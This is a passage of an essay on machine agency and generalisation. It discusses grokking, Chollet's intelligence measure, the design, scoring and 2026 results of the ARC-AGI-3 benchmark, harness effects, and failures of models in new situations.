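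They could then look back and see that the method had been forming gradually during the long period when the network seemed only to have memorised. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes an explanation in which memorising and calculating compete. Both give the right answers on the training pairs, but calculating is more efficient, and weight decay favours efficiency.

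Nobody wrote this method into the network, and it does not seem to depend on one particular combination of settings. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Some rules produced networks that only memorised. All the networks that showed grokking used the same kind of calculation with periodic waves, although one rule spread it over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in a layer and another over 254. Other researchers have found a variant in which the network averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract strategy. Developers can therefore influence whether a general method appears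 and how the network implements it, but the broad shape of the method seems to come from the mathematics of the task.

Suppose that the pair 100 and 50 was not among the training examples. Whether the network was programmed to add these numbers depends on what "programmed" means. If it means that the researchers foresaw the situation, the answer is yes, because they knew all 12,769 pairs and the right answer to each. The answer is also yes if it means that they caused the response, since their choices certainly did. If it means that they wrote the response or the method that produced it, the answer is no. If it means that the training data covered the situation, the answer is a qualified yes, because the data lacked this pair but included thousands like it.

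The generalisation argument is usually about unforeseen situations. Here the situation was foreseen, but the training procedure did not specify how to deal with it. Lovelace's formula fails in this case, because the network's builders did not have to know how to order it to add by rotation. But the network is still not a minimal agent, so a machine can have a method that nobody wrote without being an agent. The network answers one question at a time, its answers don't affect what it receives next, and it doesn't select an answer for its effects.

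### The case that training is still programming

Critics can accept all this and say that the researchers programmed the network by other means. If the researchers had labelled each pair with the difference instead of the sum, the network would have learned to subtract. Without a penalty such as weight decay, it would have gone on memorising. Repeating the training with the same data, settings and starting weights, and with every operation in the same order, produces the same network. This makes training look like compiling, which translates instructions that people can read into code that a machine can run. Programmers still wrote the program even though they didn't choose each digit of the compiled code and few ever look at it.

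The comparison is good up to a point, but a compiler translates a method that the programmer has already worked out, whereas Nanda and colleagues gave their network only questions and answers. The data and objective also don't determine the result by themselves, since the network fitted the training pairs perfectly well when it was memorising them. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and expected very many solutions to be satisfactory. The solution the network reaches also depends on the learning rule and the random initial weights. A critic can correctly reply that people chose the learning rule and decided to use random weights, but this shows only that their choices caused the result, which defenders of the generalisation argument need not deny.

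*The Start Button Problem* defends a more radical position with a thought experiment. A fully automated factory builds cars whenever a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute out of other parts, and the car works but differs from the blueprint. According to the paper, the robots executed a program that had provided for adaptation from the beginning, rather than deciding to adapt. On this view, adaptive behaviour is a way of carrying out the input, and the factory is a program rather than an agent.

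The paper gives two main reasons. First, the factory does nothing until somebody starts it, while an organism acts without being started. Second, the factory cannot refuse once started, whereas a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed. The paper also considers the objection that a programmer could build in refusal by adding a clause that makes the program ignore some instructions at random. It argues that following this clause would also be execution, and that the will opposing the instruction would be the programmer's.

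That answer is convincing about random refusals, which clearly aren't decisions. But a machine that needs a start button can still make choices after it starts. The button sets the factory running without determining which part will replace the missing one. Similarly, a sheepdog that always obeyed the whistle would still pick its own way round the flock. The power to refuse may well be necessary for moral responsibility, but minimal agency does not require it.

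The claim that adaptation is merely execution is also weak because it applies to whatever a machine might do. The paper extends it to a factory that can make any object. Two car factories might both lack a part. In one, the robots consult a list of substitutes that an engineer wrote. In the other, they simulate how the car would perform with each available part and fit the one that does best. Both factories execute a program, but only the second compares the effects of different options. Minimal agency depends on this difference, and describing both simply as execution leaves it out.

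The critics' third source of support is research that traces a model's outputs to its training documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) studied two language models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how an output would change if a given document had counted slightly more or less in training. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not the answers to simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, and they often demonstrated a procedure as a formula or code.

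This is better evidence for the critics than the factory, because it identifies human authors. Those two points may never have appeared in the model's training data, but somebody had explained how to calculate a slope, and the model's answer depended on such explanations, so Lovelace could say that the method still came from people.

The procedure did not come from the developers, though, which affects whether we should call this programming. The people who wrote those pages were explaining slopes to students, and most had no idea that a machine would learn from them. The developers could not have said which pages would matter. The finding also covers only simple problems and models that are small by present standards. It does not show that every procedure in a trained system has a human author. The adding network, for example, saw only sums and their answers, so it did not copy its procedure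 from anyone's explanation.

### Causing a capacity and choosing an act

This evidence shows that people cause a machine's capacities by choosing data and objectives and by writing the documents models learn from. Whether people also choose what the machine does with those capacities is a separate question.

Consider a move AlphaZero makes in the middle of a game. The developers' choices gave the program the weights that led to this move, but the developers did not choose the move. They had never seen the position, and they were not good enough at chess to find the move if they had. During the game, the program itself compared the available moves by how likely each was to lead to a win. In the same way, a driving instructor is part of the reason a former pupil can brake in time, but the pupil does the braking.

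A critic may object that the pupil was an agent before the first lesson, so the comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. This objection is fair. The distinction between causing a capacity and choosing an act can block the argument that, because people caused a machine's capacities, it is not an agent, but it cannot show that the machine is one.

If the designers did not choose an act, nobody may have chosen it, as when the pocket calculator displays the product of two numbers. To show that the machine chose it, we have to find something in the machine that does the choosing. The adding network has no such part, but AlphaZero has a search that compares moves by their expected results.

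Samuel's program also compared moves by their results, using a procedure Samuel had written. He reported that it could play a fairly interesting game even with the learning switched off. If it was a minimal agent, it was one even without learning, just as a robot taxi may be one although its designers wrote its whole procedure for choosing a route. Whether training is a kind of programming therefore matters less for minimal agency than either side tends to assume, because a machine can select its behaviour for its effects without being trained, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

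Learning makes it harder to know which kind of machine we have. Anyone who could read Samuel's code could see that it compared positions. Researchers have to discover what a trained network's weights do, and this took a great deal of work even for a network that only adds numbers.

It can also be hard to say to what extent the developers chose a response. Early in its training, the adding network reproduced some 3,800 answers that people had supplied one at a time, and to that extent it resembled Block's lookup machine. Later it calculated those same answers. It scored 100 per cent on them in both periods, so nobody could have told the difference from those answers alone. Large models present the same difficulty. Developers who train a chatbot to give a particular reply to a particular question have chosen that reply almost as directly as Block's programmers chose theirs, but they have chosen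 much less of what the chatbot does with a question that resembles nothing in its training.

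## How a situation is shown to be new to a machine

Anyone who claims that a question resembles nothing in a chatbot's training has to say what counts as a resemblance. They also have to say whose experience matters, because a situation that is new to one party can be familiar to another.

A chess position that has never occurred before is a new input for a chess program, but not a new kind of problem. A version of chess in which captured pieces change sides would be a new kind. A puzzle that the developers have never heard of may be familiar to the model from its training data. A problem can also be new to the model even though the developers expected problems like it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built for a competition that uses the ARC-AGI-3 games. They try a few moves at a time and keep files of the rules they have confirmed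 and the guesses they have ruled out. Nobody trained the underlying model on the test games, so each game is new to the system. But Frieder knew that the agents would meet small grid games with hidden rules, and designed their procedure for such games.

### Chollet's degrees of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is success in situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalisation requires that the situations also be new to its developers. The two are the same if we count the developers as part of the system.

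The generalisation argument needs developer-aware generalisation, since its premise is that no designer foresaw the situation. But on Chollet's definition, even a fixed program can generalise in this way. An engineer might study a sample of pictures and write rules for classifying them. If the rules also work on pictures the engineer never saw, the program shows developer-aware generalisation, but like the image classifier AlexNet, it still isn't a minimal agent.

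Chollet also ranks systems by how far they can depart from what is familiar. At the bottom are programs that do not generalise at all, such as a sorting program that has been proved correct. It may be given lists that nobody foresaw, but there is no doubt that it can sort them. The same is true of a pocket calculator and its sums. Next comes local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases from a familiar range, as when a classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs labels another one. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. A robot would show it by walking into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly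 some other animals, were capable of it.

The generalisation argument has little support below the broad level of generalisation. Success at local generalisation is hardly unforeseen, because developers train for it.

### Why skill is not enough

Nobody is born knowing chess, so if a person plays it well, we can infer that they are good at learning, and probably at learning other things too. Chollet argues that we can't infer this about a machine, because its developers can "buy" skill for it in two ways.

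One way developers can get a program to pass a test is to build in their own knowledge. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Developers can see such puzzles in advance, work out general solutions and write them into the program. In that case, Chollet says, the developers, rather than the program, are solving the test.

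The other way is to supply more data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game together with good responses. For each new situation, it returns the response stored with the most similar one. With enough recorded play, this table could master any game for which people can generate unlimited data, although it would never get better at judging similarity. It resembles Block's lookup machine but is more practical. Shieber's calculation rules out a table with an entry for every possible conversation, but Chollet's table only needs enough entries for each new situation to closely resemble a stored one.

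Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His full formula averages over many tasks and over the different courses of training a system might go through, but for a single task he sums it up as

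(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge and experience count only to the extent that they are relevant to the task. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the first scores twice as high.

Chollet tries to measure novelty with what he calls generalisation difficulty. He takes the shortest program that does perfectly in training and asks what fraction of the shortest program that does well enough on the test would still have to be added. If the test program is 1,000 bits long and 300 of them are missing, the difficulty is 0.3. The developer-aware version also takes into account information that was in the system before training began. If that supplies 200 of the missing bits, the difficulty falls to 0.1. The same task can therefore be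 much less new to a system whose developers prepared it well than to a blank one.

The shortest program that fits the training data can easily fail on later inputs. Chollet describes a classifier that learns from two points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both, but it labels −0.1 false when the correct label is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

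No general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task, so researchers can only approximate these quantities. Chollet did not calculate them for his own test, a set of 1,000 grid puzzles published with the paper, and he listed this omission first among the test's weaknesses. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions his definition, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that intelligence is nothing more. The measure also leaves the question of agency open, because Chollet assumes that the system's goal is to produce skilled programs and does not try to model why it should pursue that goal. A high score would therefore show that a system learns efficiently, but we would need other evidence that it pursues any goal.

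### The design of ARC-AGI-3

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at the kind of test his paper recommends, with tasks that are unknown to both the system and its developers and that nobody can practise in advance.

There are 135 games, each with several levels. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the cells of the grid come in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions do not help. The prompt given to AI models includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," but the player has to find out what counts as winning.

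The designers may rely only on knowledge that psychologists think people have from a very early age, such as that objects persist, that things bounce and that some things pursue goals. They may not use letters, numbers, pictures of keys or the convention that green means "go". Even the public names of the games, such as FT09, are codes that reveal nothing about the games.

The foundation also checked that players could not win by luck. It had programs try up to a million random moves in each game and required that they beat no level after the first. The standard is looser for the first level because it is a tutorial. In a game called LS20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

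To make sure that the games needed no special training, the foundation tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed it, so its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games does not mean that most people can solve any given one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the public games, all ten players completed R11L, but only four out of ten completed FT09 and two out of fourteen completed BP35.

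Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, which means the foundation uses them to test models running on companies' own servers and accepts a small risk that they will leak. GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on these. The remaining 55 are for the foundation's competition, and very few people have access to them. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so studying the public games should help only a little.

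### A test of whether two games are alike

Each game is supposed to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. As a practical check, the foundation asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

Suppose the solution to one game takes 400 lines of code and the solution to another takes 600, for a total of 1,000. The games are too alike if a single program of 500 lines or fewer solves both. A joint program of 450 lines is 55 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined, so the pair fails. If the shortest joint program takes 900 lines, it saves only 10 per cent, and the pair passes. This test is similar in spirit to Chollet's generalisation difficulty. In the 900-line case, someone who already had the 400-line solution would need about 500 more lines to solve the other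 game, or five-sixths of what it takes to solve that game from scratch.

The test is more lenient than it looks, though. A 450-line program that solves both games also solves the second one on its own, so the 600-line solution was longer than it had to be. If 400 and 600 lines are the shortest possible solutions, no joint program can be shorter than 600 lines. That is only 40 per cent less than 1,000, so the pair will pass whatever the games have in common, even if the 600-line program also solves the first game unchanged. In practice people don't write the shortest possible programs, so the test can identify games that are close copies of each other. But passing it is weak evidence that preparation for one game would not help with another.

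It also compares the games only with each other. Two completely different games can both appear in a model's training data.

### Scoring a first encounter

The scoring is meant to reward players who learn a game quickly. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the machine can reason or make notes as much as it likes between them.

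ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the baseline as the "upper median" of the first-time players who completed the level. If five people finished it in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30. With four finishers, it would be the slower of the middle two. Against a baseline of 30, a machine that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or about 56 per cent, and one that takes 60 scores 25 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this scoring as a quadratic penalty on exploration.

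Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fourth has a weight of 4/15, so our machine's 56 per cent there would add 15 percentage points to its score for the game, while matching the baseline would add about 27. A machine that beats the baseline can score up to 115 per cent on a level, to make up for a slightly weak level elsewhere, but no game score can exceed 100 per cent.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median after finding that, in at least one level, a single unlucky early choice could rule out a minimal solution. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum writer momom2 objects that the metric guarantees high human scores and in practice tests whether a machine matches the best human. The second objection is exaggerated, because the baseline is a median. But the median excludes everyone who failed the level, so 100 per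 cent represents the pace of a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the pace of a typical player. momom2 is also right that the cap hides how far a machine surpasses people.

The more serious difficulty for the generalisation argument is that prior familiarity improves the score just as fast learning does. In its own data on people, the foundation compares the best first attempts with the fewest moves needed by someone who already knows the game, and attributes the difference to exploring. A machine that hardly explores may have worked out the rules unusually fast, or it may have known them, or something like them, from the start. We can't tell which from the score, so the evidence that the games were new to the machine has to come from somewhere else.

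### How novelty leaks away

Keeping the test games secret is part of the evidence that they are new to the machine, because a high score means very little without that secrecy. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying people's recorded moves. Like Block's lookup machine, though on a smaller scale, it succeeds because people supplied the right responses in advance.

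Keeping the test games secret prevents this kind of cheating, but it does not stop developers from preparing a system for the type of game. They can write strategies for such games into the harness or train the model on large numbers of imitations. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official rankings, and it describes how such training could have worked with its older puzzles. Developers would ask a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type. A program would check the solutions, which is easy for these puzzles, and the developers would train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. They would repeat this, perhaps until they had millions of examples. The exact secret puzzles would still be new to the model, but each would have many similar puzzles in the training data. The model would therefore need to adapt very little, like Chollet's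 table with its densely packed entries.

The foundation believes that this happened to both sets of older puzzles, intentionally or not. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think had already learned the puzzles' colour code. This is weak evidence of mass-produced practice, because the puzzles had been public since 2019 and a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages.

*PotARCin* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained on the public training set of the original puzzles. Chollet had published that set partly for developers to use, so this wasn't improper, but it changes what a good result shows. *PotARCin* uses 50 new handmade puzzles to estimate how models would do on unseen ones. This deals with exact repetition, but the new puzzles are deliberately of the same type as the originals. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the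 reasoning of the leading models at the time was still limited by what their training data covered, and that this had created new forms of contamination.

The same question arises for GPT-6 Astra. By the time ARC Prize published its results in September 2026, the public games had been available for about six months, and a few of them for longer, so OpenAI's developers could have known what type of game to expect. This does not show that they trained the model on imitations, but keeping the test games secret does not rule it out. There is therefore good reason to think the particular games were new to the model and its developers, but much less reason to think the type of game was.

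### Test designers anticipate too

Somebody foresaw every situation in ARC-AGI-3, because a designer invented each game's rules and decided what would count as winning. This does not refute the generalisation argument, which concerns what the machine's builders foresaw, not what its testers did. But the test can include only games that designers can think of, that a computer can score and that at least two of about ten people can complete. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A machine could do well on all of them and still be helpless in a situation that nobody would think to put in a test.

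Chollet suggested that a program could invent the tasks instead. He saw a danger in a fixed program, because developers could work out how it generates tasks or use it to produce unlimited practice material. He proposed a "teacher" program that keeps learning, looks for tasks that are new and challenging for a particular system, and draws on an outside source of complexity such as the real world. No one would need to foresee the individual tasks, but the developers would still know that their system would face a stream of unfamiliar tasks, and they could prepare it for that.

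Developers can anticipate anything in this very general sense, by expecting surprises and building a system that learns. A fire service does the same when it trains its crews for unusual fires, expecting some to occur but not deciding what a crew should do at any particular one. The generalisation argument depends on how much of the response the preparation already contained. Chollet's developer-aware difficulty measures this in principle, but for a large model nobody can calculate it or check all the training data for similar situations. Testers can make it less likely that a model has encountered something similar by keeping their games secret and as varied as possible, but they can't rule it out.

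## How machines have done in new situations

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games, but in November one scored 100 per cent. Much of what people wrote that year about machines and novelty, including parts of the foundation's own paper, was out of date within months.

### From half a per cent to a hundred

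The launch scores in *ARC-AGI-3* range from 0.1 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Karten, in *Continual Harness*, puts the best verified score at the end of June at 1.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

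When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, an eightfold rise from Sol's 7.8 in about two months. Many people compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent instead, but that comparison is unfair because Astra got the higher score with a different harness, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

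Some recent models still do very badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, solves 96.5 per cent of the foundation's original grid puzzles and 81.7 per cent of the harder second set, but scores 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A machine can therefore do very well on one kind of new problem and fail at another. Training may have made the older puzzles familiar. It may also be harder to discover a rule by acting than to infer it from given examples.

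### How the play changed

In the spring, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to see how the models were losing. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives their scores as 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was useful for. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

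The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted moves on ideas that make sense only in Breakout.

In the game KA59, Opus won the first level in 37 moves while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered. The first win matters to the generalisation argument because Opus did the right thing in an unfamiliar game without understanding it, so success on one level is poor evidence of understanding.

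At its maximum reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it needed about half as many. It also invented a notation for its notes. In the game S5I5 it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a list of changes to make, in order, to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Other entries recorded which cell to click for each operation. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

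Before the launch, the foundation had expected that machines might win games but would need far more exploration than people. It now says that the leading models' results are closer to all-or-nothing, and that once a model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

These results made several of the March paper's claims out of date. AI no longer scores below 1 per cent, the best models no longer struggle to perform consistently without a lot of outside help, and AI has now saturated ARC-AGI-3, which the paper called the only general test of its kind that AI had not yet saturated.

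The paper's explanation for the low scores is harder to refute. According to the paper, these models can reason well only in fields that their training covers and where answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Astra's success is evidence against this explanation, because Astra had to discover the rules of each game. But the explanation could still be right if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

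### How much of the success belongs to the harness

The ARC Prize testing policy describes the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. The model can carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress the record when it gets long (compaction).

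OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work the game out afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and compressed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

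Constantin concludes that Astra's near-perfect score came from the harness. The best evidence is a run with the Provider Adapter in which the foundation set Astra's reasoning effort to "none". Astra still scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness, so memory mattered more than the effort setting. But with the same two features, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, even on the easier public games, so the harness can't explain the difference between Sol and Astra.

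Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December, in which other models show similar gaps.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
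| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The harness's memory is useful only if the model works out something worth keeping. Their contributions therefore multiply, like the width and height of a rectangle, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the success is due to the harness. For the generalisation argument, it is more useful to ask what the harness's builders put into it.

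The Provider Adapter contained nothing about the games. It let the model keep its own conclusions, which is much less than telling it what to conclude. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and if the forgetting were cured, we would not credit the cure with solving the puzzles.

Still, the foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0 on BP35 with or without the harness. Neither game was among those three, so the harness evidently helped with one unfamiliar game and not with another. The March paper takes this as clear evidence that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games, which is too strong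 a conclusion.

The Decoder reports that Chollet later ruled out harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, although he granted that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue".

The foundation now reports results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those terms. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Its results are more informative about agency, because the standard harness partly measures how well a model performs despite forgetting.

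Much more human thought went into the Schema harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* as a way to make models play like physicists. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Without any change to the models' weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99 per cent on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35. The scoring was generous, because any game that scored below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the team kept the higher score. This can raise the average even if the second setup is no better than the first, but it can't account for a rise from 13.3 per cent to 95.35.

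Zeng and colleagues deserve credit for the method of investigation, but the models had to use it to find the rules of each game. Similarly, a teacher who explains how to run an experiment has not made the pupil's discovery. Minimal agency does not require a system to invent its own procedure, as the example of the robot taxi showed. A critic can still fairly object that the system no longer came up with its own way of handling unfamiliar situations, and that this was the impressive part.

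In April, ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which is listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The harness scored 95.3 per cent on the public games at a time when no leading model reached 1 per cent with the official setup. Sol scored almost exactly the same with Schema, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the thinking people did in advance.

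Entrants in the foundation's competition had to run their systems offline on modest hardware, and they drew different lessons about how much to build into them. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. It had told ARC Prize at an earlier stage that hand-crafted tools made its system worse, and that its gains came from better models and from giving the model the games as images. Frieder, whose best entry scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, attributes success to many complementary design and training choices. One of Frieder's selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of earlier runs.

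The division between harness and model also changes. The March paper predicted that the best general ideas in harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first added to GPT-3. A model can also write parts of a harness itself. Given a place to run code, Astra wrote its own planners and search programs for each game, and small libraries of them for longer games. Zeng and colleagues had to build a harness to get earlier models to work like this.

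### A problem nobody had solved

The designers of these games knew how to win them. Nobody knew the answer to the invariant subspace problem.

The problem is about operators, which are rules that turn each vector in a space into another while respecting addition and scaling. Spinning a globe is a three-dimensional example. Points on the axis stay on the axis, and points in the plane of the equator stay in that plane, so mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces. A Hilbert space generalises ordinary space and can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

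On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which solves the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version then passed computer proof checkers.

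The model can't have copied this answer from its training data, because no answer existed. Nor does anyone get five pages of correct mathematics by chance. This result is the best evidence so far against the suspicion that a machine's successes are really someone else's work.

People had already done a lot of work on the problem, however. Mathematicians stated it precisely decades ago, and Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators with no such subspace on other infinite-dimensional spaces. Their work was very probably in the training data of any model that learned from the mathematical literature. A computer can also check a proof line by line, so a system can discard its failed attempts. The result therefore fits the March paper's account of where these models succeed, since mathematics has both a rich literature and exact checking. Faisal reports that the foundation takes a similar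 view of this year's mathematics, in which AI worked through open problems once people had formalised them. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, is meant to require genuinely new ideas.

The answer was new to everybody, but anyone at Anthropic could have foreseen that a model would face this problem. The games are better evidence of coping with an unforeseen situation, because the player has to find out what the problem is.

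A finished proof is also weak evidence of minimal agency, because it doesn't show whether the system chose its steps for what they would lead to. The adding network also learned a method nobody had written for it, and it was not an agent. A record of the approaches the model tried and gave up would be much more useful than the proof.

### Failures outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The tasks were operations on short strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so A became N. Another moved each letter one position along the string. The models learned to perform two operations in a row and write out the steps.

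The models were perfect on combinations they had been trained on, but got almost nothing right on a new combination, even when they had been trained on both of its parts in other combinations. They also failed on strings of a different length. Some models wrote out the correct steps and then gave a wrong answer. A little training on the new cases quickly fixed these failures. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the models covering more cases rather than learning to generalise.

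These models were tiny and were trained only on letter strings, so the study does not show that large models fail in the same way. The adding network was also tiny, and it did learn a general method, although it was tested only on the kind of questions it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues do establish that perfect scores and sensible-looking reasoning can depend on a close match with the training data.

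Something similar happened with much larger models in the spring replays. GPT-5.5 played LS20 as if it were Breakout, falling back on a familiar pattern that did not fit. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra overcame this problem on almost every game, so the failures of one generation of models are a poor guide to the limits of the next.

Outside the laboratory, several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure in the autumn, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than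 comparable human drivers.

The blunders are compatible with the safety record, because ordinary driving makes up nearly all of those miles. Waymo's engineers must have expected roadworks and closures, though they cannot have listed every arrangement of cones, signs and police cars. The cars failed at a new case of a familiar type, which is an easier test than a game with unknown rules.

### Whether failure counts against agency

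People also fail in new situations, and nobody doubts that they are agents. When ten members of the public tried the game VC33 for ARC Prize, six finished all seven levels, but one finished only two and another finished none. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

Failing at a task doesn't show that a machine lacks minimal agency, because an agent chooses behaviour for its effects and can be wrong about them. When Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets in KA59, its reasoning record showed that it expected the clicks to fill them. If that record reflects what produced the clicks reasonably well, Opus was pursuing a goal with a false belief about how to reach it.

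Failure can still undermine the evidence for agency by changing the best explanation of earlier successes. Zhao and colleagues' models at first seemed to have learned two operations that they could combine freely. After the models failed on new combinations, it was more plausible that they had learned particular combinations instead.

How a machine responds to failure is better evidence of whether it is an agent than the failure itself. Opus responded badly, sticking to its theory of the game long after the theory had stopped working. People do this too, but a machine that never changed what it did, whatever the results, would not be choosing its actions for their effects.

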